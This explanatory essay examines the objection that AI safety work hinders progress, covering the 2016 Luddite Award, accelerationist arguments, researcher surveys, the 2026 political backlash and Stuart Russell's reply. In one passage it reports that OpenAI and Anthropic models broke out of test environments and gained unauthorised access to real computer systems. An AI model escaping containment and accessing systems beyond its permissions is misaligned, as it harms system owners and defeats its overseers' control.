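# The objection that AI safety is against progress, and the argument that AI's benefits depend on safety

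## The objection and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, driving a car or reading a medical scan. For more than a decade, scientists and company heads have warned that it could do great harm, and even cause human extinction. Critics often reply that people who issue such warnings ignore the good that AI can do and hold back progress. A Washington think tank gave out a mock prize on those grounds in January 2016, and in September 2026 the president of the United States made a similar complaint on social media.

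People in the AI industry are on both sides of the dispute. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head two of the leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among those who warn about AI's risks. Some of the fiercest critics of these warnings are investors in the industry.

### What safety work consists of

Developers train a modern AI system to score well on an objective they choose, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Alignment means getting such a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because an objective that looks right can leave out most of what people care about. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites the example of social media algorithms, which were given the goal of raising clicks and learned to do so by manipulating what users want.

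Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity, including extinction and permanent loss of human control over AI. Much of the public argument is about this risk, but people who work on safety also deal with smaller harms, such as fraud, bad medical advice and damage done by recommendation algorithms.

Safety work, meaning any effort to reduce harm from AI, covers four activities:

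- Technical research: finding out how to align AI systems, how to see what goes on inside them and how to test them for dangerous abilities.
- Safeguards on products: filters, monitoring and access limits that keep people from misusing a released model, and keep the model itself from doing damage.
- Regulation: laws and official rules that bind developers, such as a duty to test a model before release.
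- Deliberate slowing: holding back the growth of AI's capabilities. Some people want a full stop. Others want pacing, which means slower growth, so that safety work can keep up, while development continues.

Many people favour one of these and oppose the rest. A good argument against a pause is not an argument against a filter, and someone who funds technical research may detest regulation. Yet people on both sides talk about "AI safety" as if it were a single thing to support or resist.

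### Three claims that travel together

The objection has a similar problem. It usually arrives as one complaint, but it contains three claims:

- (a) People who warn of AI's risks ignore its benefits.
- (b) To warn of AI's risks is to be against AI.
- (c) Safety work slows progress, and so costs lives and wealth.

Claim (a) is about what certain people pay attention to, so we can check it against their books, research programmes and survey answers. It may be true of only some of them, since a campaigner with thirty seconds on television leaves out more than a researcher with three hundred pages.

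Claim (b) is partly a matter of logic. Someone can warn about a technology's dangers without wanting to give it up, just as a doctor can list a drug's side effects without being against medicine. But some people who warn about AI do want development to stop, so the claim is also partly factual. The evidence on that part is what people who warn about AI ask for and where they choose to work.

Claim (c) is about consequences, and it could be true even if (a) and (b) were both false. A researcher who likes AI and knows its benefits may still delay a cure by a year. How plausible (c) is depends heavily on the kind of safety work. Deliberately slowing AI slows progress by definition, so the only open question is whether the delay is worth the benefits people miss because the technology arrives later than it could have. It is doubtful that technical research slows progress, because a system that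 does what its users intend is also a better product. Several bodies of evidence bear on (c): how accidents and rules affected earlier technologies, especially nuclear power; whether accidents and distrust now limit the use of AI; what users lose because of safeguards; and estimates that compare the benefits lost through delay with the reduction in risk.

The idea that the danger is imaginary or very remote often accompanies these three. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, once compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark Russell quotes and disputes. Anyone who agrees with Ng will regard whatever is given up for safety as wasted. But (c) does not depend on the danger being imaginary, since someone can think the risk is real and still think that reducing it would require giving up too much.

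### A prize for alarmists

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst case of hostility to technology. The award was named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. According to ITIF (2015), modern Luddites want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". The ten nominees in December 2015 included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against killer robots, opponents of genetically improved food, states that had banned red-light cameras, and Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science.

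The AI alarmists won with 27 percent after a month of public voting. Nearly three quarters of the voters thought something else was worse, and a poll that anyone could join is poor evidence about public opinion. ITIF said it gave the award because alarm distracts people from AI's enormous benefits and because panic could hold up progress by discouraging public and private investment. The first reason is a mild form of (a), and the second is a form of (c). ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, complained of "feverish hand-wringing" and said that the country should be "accelerating AI development, not raising fears about its destructive potential".

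Atkinson did not assert (b). He denied that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, the two most famous people he was criticizing, were personally Luddites, and he pointed out that Musk was spending heavily on AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe". So ITIF did not object to technical research, one of the four kinds of safety work. It objected to frightening talk, which it argued would alarm policymakers and the public, erode support for research, and delay AI. The announcement did not estimate how much investment was at stake, and spending on AI boomed enormously over the following decade. The warnings plainly did not prevent that boom, though nobody can observe how large it would have been without them.

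The next month, *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, in ACM Ubiquity, sharply criticized the award. It argued that the original Luddites did not oppose innovation in general but broke the machines that threatened to put them out of work, and that the threat was real. It also asked whether the people behind the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that took ozone-destroying chemicals off the market, were Luddites too. The article dismissed fears about vaccines and genetically modified food as unfounded or bogus, but said critics should answer them by pointing out the errors, without name-calling.

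Other critics soon put the charge more strongly. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the fear of AI to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into the looms. He also gave the objection its best-known wording: "Doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI". He had in mind fewer medical errors and fewer car accidents. The word "often" makes this a claim about frequency, which somebody could check by reading the predictions.

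In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, clashed publicly with Elon Musk over AI. "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars", he said, and against better diagnosis of the sick. Anyone who argues against AI does argue against whatever good it would bring. But Musk had urged American state governors that July to regulate AI early, and Zuckerberg's remark treated this as a call to abolish it.

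Russell, who quotes both men, found it bizarre to call anyone who mentions risks "against AI", and asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He also argued that nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits, and that failing to mitigate its risks will leave no benefits to enjoy. This argument has become the standard reply to the objection.

### From manifesto to government policy

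The most forceful advocate of claim (c) was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the creation of AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen says are ideas rather than people, including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

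Simple arithmetic supports the first of those statements. Suppose that AI will one day produce a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year. Each month of delay then means 50,000 more deaths. Part (c) of the objection most needs an answer because it does not depend on the people who caused the delay being ignorant or hostile. But the arithmetic leaves out anyone whom faster AI might kill, and it assumes that the safety work in question causes delay. The word "murder" also implies intent, which the arithmetic cannot show.

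People who hold that AI should advance as fast as possible, because its benefits outweigh its risks, are called accelerationists. In 2025 the US government began to express a similar view. At an international summit on AI in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", using a word Atkinson had used nine years earlier. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute kept much of its testing work, so the change was partly one of vocabulary, but it showed that officials had come to avoid the word "safety".

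In ITIF's 2016 version of (c), delay meant losing productivity, jobs and wages. The government's 2025 version adds that if America slows and China does not, the benefits will still arrive but China will control them. This strengthens the case against one country slowing alone, but it is a much weaker argument against technical research or a slowdown that both countries accept.

### The resignation of September 2026

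The argument reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI research.

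On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on the social network X that he was resigning. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses human beings. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

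The older forms of the objection, which hold that safety advocates are blind to what AI can achieve, do not fit Coxon well. He had spent three years inside the companies that build AI, and he told readers not to underestimate a technology that would soon "revolutionize any field overnight". That is a higher estimate of what AI can do than many enthusiasts would give, though it is a claim about AI's power and not quite an acknowledgement of its benefits.

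The political effects came quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke in favour of slowing down.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Donald Trump on AI, responded in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, saying "I think this is becoming a panic". Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. He had for some time been describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Now he and the other hosts of his podcast, *All-In*, spoke of a "psyop", a covert operation to manipulate opinion, which they tied to the election season and to the competition AI companies face from freely available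 models. On 14 September Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was putting fears about AI in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

Officials soon named effective altruism as the conspiracy. The movement, about two decades old, uses evidence and reasoning to work out how time and money can do the most good. It began with causes such as malaria prevention. Some of its members later concluded that protecting future generations from catastrophe matters most, and donors within the movement have paid for alignment research for years (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" as part of a wider pro-AI meme campaign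 in which, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo by a Trump political adviser then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). The adviser wrote that the effective altruism movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", accused it of putting "shrimp over families" (some members study the welfare of shrimp), and named Amodei among the people who had built its network. Amodei has said repeatedly that he is not a member, and has publicly promoted AI's benefits. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said of the label, "I don't identify with that terminology". They do have ties to the movement, though. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and several early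 employees and backers of Anthropic came from the same circles. Not all the movement's critics are Trump allies. One Democratic donor, an entrepreneur with money in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are crazy and dangerous.

Most of this is (b) in a harsher form. Zuckerberg had said that people who warn about AI are against AI, and the memo's author and the Pentagon account implied that they are against America. Very little of this criticism addresses whether the models are dangerous or what harm a slowdown would do. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the administration's more substantive argument, which is (c): regulation could cede ground to China, and a slowdown could sink a stock market that AI shares have driven up. One can assess that argument without knowing anyone's views on unrelated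 subjects.

### Who paid for what

Each side accuses the other of running a campaign with hidden backers. Wang (2026) makes the fullest case against the safety advocates in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through old jobs, forum accounts and political donations, and Encode through its funders. Two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, had accepted donations from Anthropic.

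These links show that the letter's organisers know one another and share some funding, but not that anyone planned the crisis. Both nonprofits' help was acknowledged in the letter, and OpenAI's agents caused the incident that started these events. Some of the links are also weak. One is a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt" and said he had left two months before his equity vested. If so, he probably did not give the warning for money, though he may still have had help with the publicity.

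The case against the critics comes mainly from the Midas Project, which is itself an advocacy group in the dispute. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), the group's Tyler Johnston sorted more than 10,000 X posts, collected by keyword search, into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Much of the volume came from an overlapping set of accounts: the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and political groups with industry ties, including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concedes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, but he concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

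Johnston's study cannot be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry, because he went looking for accounts that were pushing the story. He also found busy posters with no known industry ties, a few of them on the left, who regard the fears as hype by AI companies. And a spike in criticism after a huge news event would be expected from sincere critics as well as paid ones.

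In November, Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers had "likely" taken money over the past year to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Dowdell worked from the links in their posts, which passed through a tracking service that he ties to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Urban Legend declined to comment. The tracked links make it probable that the network as a whole was paid, but they seldom identify the client. Safety advocates were only one of several targets, and the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke"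 and that the administration is right about selling American chips to China.

Innovation Council Action has close ties to Sacks. A company filing in Utah lists three directors, and Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, identified two of them as the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Craft replied that it is "not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group and the White House did not respond. The group may have less money than its reputation suggests, since the $100 million it promised to spend on the 2026 elections never appeared.

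None of this seems to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. He also judges that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign. One poll cannot show a trend, and any increase could also have come from Coxon's posts, the hacking incidents and the warnings from company heads, which all fell within the same few weeks.

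## Do people who study AI risk ignore its benefits?

Claim (a), that people who warn of AI's risks ignore its benefits, could be about what they believe, what they publish, or what the campaigners among them tell the public. The evidence is different for each, because a researcher may expect AI to cure diseases but never write about it.

### What writers on AI risk have published

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was an early collective statement of concern, an open letter from an American nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. The signers called AI's potential benefits "huge" and wrote that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". They wanted more research on how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls", and they stated the aim of that research: "our AI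 systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask for regulation or a slowdown, or mention extinction.

The letter came out on 11 January 2015 with more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. The total later passed 11,000. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed, and ITIF criticized them a year later when it gave AI alarmists its mock prize. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to spread the idea that superintelligence could kill everyone, signed too. So did Oren Etzioni, who later complained that doom-and-gloom predictions often leave out AI's benefits.

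The best-known people worried about AI in 2015 had signed a letter that begins with its benefits, but this is weak evidence of how much weight they gave those benefits. A letter that both Etzioni and Yudkowsky could accept was bound to be mild, and signing it took little effort. Musk and Hawking had been much blunter elsewhere. In October 2014 Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and that December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Far more people probably heard those remarks than read the letter, and ITIF had reason to call the remarks alarming.

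Longer works are better evidence of interest in AI's benefits than brief mentions, which may be only a courtesy. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about how things could go wrong, but his *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores what would give life meaning once technology had solved humanity's practical problems. Even Yudkowsky, a far more pessimistic writer, published a series of essays around 2009 on what would make a technologically advanced future worth living in.

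In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Dario Amodei guessed that powerful AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. By "powerful AI" he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. Amodei (2026) repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the risks, so the benefits and risks he describes are those of the same kind of system.

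Amodei's account also supports the critics. In the second essay, he said he had written the first to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which safety advocates and accelerationists both seemed to have failed to do. As the head of Anthropic, he has a commercial reason to want AI's benefits praised. But he has also worked among safety researchers for years and knows what they write.

His complaint is narrower than claim (a), because a writer can acknowledge benefits without describing what they would look like. The 2015 letter, for example, covers disease and poverty in half a sentence and refers readers to an attached document for details, but those details are about research. That companion paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), also mentions "unprecedented benefits to humanity" and then gives many examples of worthwhile safety research.

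### What AI researchers expect

Surveys give more direct evidence of what researchers believe. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues how they expect the technology to turn out. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, reports a survey from 2024. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of those invited.

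The most useful question for claim (a) was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Because the points had to add up to 100, respondents had to put a number on the benefits as well as the dangers.

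| Result of the 2023 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad | 68% |
| Of these optimists, those who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance | 48% |
| Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, those who gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance | 59% |
| Respondents who gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, depending on the question | 38–51% |
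| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% |

Multiplying the first two figures shows that about a third of all respondents expected a good outcome on balance but also saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Most of the pessimists saw a real chance of an extremely good future. AI Impacts noted in a summary that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". Claim (a) is therefore not true of this group, because most of the people who gave catastrophe a sizeable chance had not dismissed the possible benefits.

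There are obvious reasons to be cautious about these numbers, and the survey drew several critical responses, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Five in six of the researchers invited did not reply. Grace is not a neutral party, having signed the 2015 letter as a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, though she defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* as "substantially stronger than is typical" for surveys of AI researchers. The answers also shift with the wording, as the range from 38 to 51 percent shows, and nobody has a track record in predicting human extinction.

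These problems matter a great deal for estimating how dangerous AI is, but they matter less here, where the only issue is what the respondents believed. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the sample overrepresents the people whom critics accuse of ignoring the benefits, yet two thirds of respondents still expected more good than bad.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and reached a conclusion that at first seems to conflict with Grace's. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Part of the difference is that AI Impacts asked for predictions, while the London survey asked about attitudes and priorities. People often have odd attitudes to small probabilities, so someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked for a number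 and still not count it among their main concerns about AI.

A bigger problem with this evidence is that most AI researchers do not warn the public about AI's risks, so a survey of the whole field reveals little about the minority who do. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gives some idea of how much the two groups may differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one of Grace's questions, on the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. The Harvard audience gave a median of around 50 percent before hearing the speakers. The comparison is rough, because these people had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different and more than two years of rapid progress separated the surveys,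 but it suggests that people drawn to the subject are much more pessimistic than the field. Their high estimates don't show how good they expect the future to be if humanity survives.

The distance may also be shrinking. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If that figure is roughly right for the field, and if researchers have not become much more pessimistic since 2023, then many researchers must both expect AI to do more good than harm and want it to arrive more slowly.

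### What campaigners tell the public

Claim (a) is much more accurate about campaigns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally make online videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips came for advice on how to spread the message that "rogue artificial intelligence could wipe out humankind". Videos based on that advice are unlikely to give a balanced account of AI's benefits, for example in medicine.

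Campaigners do not necessarily see themselves as hostile to technology. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who joined a London protest that February wrote that the placards "weren’t anti-technology", that the marchers were asking for a pause, and that she relies on technology for her own job. Her account is sympathetic, and it bears more on whether the marchers opposed AI than on whether they discussed its benefits, since a placard can easily leave out the benefits without being anti-technology.

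Studies of which warnings work best provide the most awkward evidence for safety advocates. *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* reports a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage mobilised people most. On an index that set its score at 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

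Such work was partly meant to help campaigners. When Social Change Lab applied for money to run message tests on AI risk, its budget included a workshop for practitioners. An American test with 1,063 respondents had already produced a similar ranking. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about jobs and children moved people most and messages about existential risk least. They suggested some psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see themselves in a story about the end of the species.

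The British trial appears to be the one that *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) cited as evidence of bad faith. Andrew Ng no longer mocks people who fear extinction, as he did in his remark about Mars. He says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely hold that fear, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that poll the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI", and he advises readers to ask whether a critic's position is consistent or just changes to whatever will sway the public at the moment.

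This is a serious charge. An organisation that worries mainly about extinction but talks about data centres' water use because that polls better is misleading its audience about its reasons, and has little incentive to tell them anything good about AI. But the trial does not show that any campaign has done this. It ranks harms by their effect on readers, and a harm that scores well may still be real. Ng himself calls AI-enabled warfare alarming and job losses tragic. Message testing is also routine in politics and advertising, including on the industry's side of this dispute, where chatbot advertisements do not normally mention the product's failures.

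The tests do weaken one excuse for leaving out the benefits, that people will support safety measures only if they are frightened. Engagious (2026), an American message-testing firm, found that respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In its first script, the firm had asked them to worry because Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had issued warnings, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. If support for the policies does not depend on fear, campaigners would lose little by admitting that AI also does a lot of good.

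Campaign messages are therefore poor evidence of what the people behind them believe, and so are statements that praise AI's benefits. An open letter may begin with those benefits because its drafters care about them, or because that opening attracts more signatures.

### When it is fair to write only about risks

Nobody accuses air accident investigators of ignoring the benefits of aviation when their reports leave them out, because their job is to find out why a plane crashed and airlines already advertise the benefits. AI has a similar division of labour. Companies with very large advertising budgets describe what their products can do, and a few thousand people study how those products could go wrong.

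In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gave a related reason for having said so little about AI's benefits until then. He thought market forces would deliver most of them whatever he said, while the risks depended more on people's choices, so his time would make more difference if he spent it on risks. He also feared that he would sound like a propagandist if he dwelt on the good his own company's product would do.

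Writing only about AI's risks works if readers learn about its benefits elsewhere. Readers of a technical paper on deceptive models already know what models are for, but someone who learns about AI only from short videos may not. In an experiment that the University of Zurich described in 2025, texts about existential threats made participants more afraid of those threats, but they still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. This is mildly reassuring, because warnings about one danger did not make people forget the others. But the experiment only compared dangers with each other, so a warning might still make people less hopeful about AI.

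A researcher who works out how to detect deception in a model can leave the study of AI's benefits to others without misleading anyone. This division of labour doesn't work for a writer who recommends slowing AI, because that recommendation requires weighing the benefits against the risks. Amodei concentrated on risks because he expected the benefits to come anyway, but under a pause they would come later. An accelerationist who asks for full speed also needs to consider the risks.

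Some well-known statements seem to give less weight to AI's benefits than their opening lines suggest. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI company employees' letter, begins by saying that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". It then argues that society may need the option to slow AI development in order to realise that potential. The letter uses the benefits as a reason for slowing down and doesn't mention what people would lose while they waited. Its signers can fairly reply that they asked only for the tools to slow AI, and that those losses would have to be weighed when somebody proposed to use them.

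People who signed the Statement on Superintelligence cannot give that reply. The Future of Life Institute published the statement in 2025, and more than 134,000 people have signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its short preamble acknowledges that AI tools may bring health and prosperity. But neither condition for lifting the ban mentions the benefits people would forgo under it, so it is unclear how large those benefits would have to be for the signers to change their minds.

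In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei comes closer to weighing AI's risks against its benefits, and the benefits visibly affect how much regulation he supports. He argues that government action can "destroy economic value" and that people who doubt the risks may turn out to be right, so rules should impose the least burden needed to do the job. He leaves room for much stronger measures if the evidence of danger becomes stronger.

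## The argument that risk presupposes benefits and benefits require safety

People who write only about AI's risks may still want its benefits. Claim (b), that to warn of AI's risks is to be against AI, therefore needs an answer of its own, and the best-known one comes from Stuart Russell. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, called the objection "precisely backwards". His argument fits into five lines:

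1. AI can become dangerous on a large scale only if people do a great deal of research on it.
2. People do that research only because they expect AI to bring benefits.
3. So anyone who believes in the danger must also believe in the benefits.
4. If nobody mitigates the risks, there will be no benefits.
5. So anyone who wants the benefits has a reason to support work on the risks.

If line 3 is right, nobody can consistently warn about AI while denying that it is useful. If line 5 is right, people who love AI should be among the first to fund safety work.

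### Etzioni, Russell and the nuclear engineers

Russell had been comparing AI with nuclear engineering for years. In a 2014 comment quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he said that aligning AI with human values was intrinsic to the field, "much as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research". He added that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed to him "both infeasible and misdirected" given AI's potential benefits.

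The comparison became an argument about benefits in 2016, after Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat. His evidence was a one-question poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a professional association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent thought it would never happen. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of these experts saw a threat. He also complained about doom-and-gloom predictions in the same article.

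Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll was about dates, not danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They also noted that Nick Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, expected success in controlling AI to bring "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". They called Etzioni's complaint about overlooked benefits nonsense. They argued that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not overlooking cheap electricity, and that the prospect of cheap electricity is no reason to stop trying to prevent meltdowns.

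Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He neither defended nor withdrew his remark about benefits.

The part of the comparison about stopping work on meltdowns is unfair to Etzioni, because he had signed the 2015 letter asking for research on making AI safe. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he later listed warning signs that very capable AI was close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

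The comparison does expose the mistake in (b), though. A reactor designer and a protester at the gate might give the same warning about meltdowns, so listeners cannot tell from the warning alone whether the speaker wants more reactors or fewer. But Russell chose the designer as his example, and (b) is true of many of the protesters. The comparison therefore shows that someone can warn about AI without being against it, but it does not show how many of the people who warn about AI are in fact against it.

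Pinker, the cognitive scientist, objects that the comparison is too favorable to AI safety. In a conversation with Russell, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential ...* (2020), he said that scenarios in which AI ends the human species are speculation, unlike the ordinary engineering work of finding how a system could fail. This is a serious objection to the idea that the danger is real, but it does not support (b), since an engineer who worries about an impossible kind of meltdown is mistaken but is not against electricity.

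Russell concedes in his book that some worries about AI do point towards stopping research. His main worry is that people will give machines badly chosen objectives, and the remedy for that is better design, not a halt to research. But he also discusses the "gorilla problem", which is that humans might end up at the mercy of machines, as gorillas are of humans, just because the machines are more intelligent. Russell agrees that preventing this by never building superintelligence would require limits on research. It is therefore far-fetched to suspect someone of wanting a ban because she talks about badly chosen objectives, but more reasonable if she objects to any machine more intelligent than people.

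Russell's chapter ends with a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander, who repeated it in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. They differ only in which point they put first. This was a fair description of much of the debate in 2019, but it no longer is, now that so many people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Even the signatories need not object to the AI tools that people already use.

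### Whether danger implies benefits

The claim that nobody would do AI research without expecting benefits depends on who would benefit. In his magazine article, Russell wrote that without potential benefits there would be "no impetus for AI research". In the book he wrote "no economic or social impetus", which allows for research that benefits only the people who do it.

Tobacco is the standard example of a product that made its sellers rich while killing its customers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions tobacco companies to explain why people whose careers and stock options depend on AI might deny its risks. But the example weakens Russell's premise, because heavy investment in a product is evidence that investors expect a profit, and only sometimes evidence that the product benefits society. Russell's favourite example, the social media algorithm that earns money by making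 its users more predictable, weakens the premise for the same reason.

Rivalry can also drive research. Russell tells how the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, just as an arms race with Nazi Germany was beginning. Russell writes that there was "no possibility of developing nuclear technology for the greater good". After demonstrating a chain reaction in his laboratory a few years later, Szilard had little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Governments then built the bomb largely because they feared an enemy would build it first. A government could pursue AI for the same reason today, even if it expected the race to leave every country worse off.

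Sometimes the hoped-for benefits do not arrive. AI research boomed in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and both booms collapsed when the machines turned out not to be good enough. Yampolskiy adds the case of someone who builds a dangerous AI on purpose and sees the harm to others as the benefit.

A more defensible version of the premise is that people do AI research because somebody expects to gain something from it. It follows only that anyone who believes in the danger must believe that somebody expects a gain, which is much weaker than line 3. The difference hardly matters in practice for AI, because almost everyone in the dispute accepts that AI could do a great deal of good. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) reports "general agreement among the speakers" at a debate that AI could greatly improve society, for instance by alleviating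 poverty. The speakers did not need Russell's argument to agree on this, and they still had plenty to debate.

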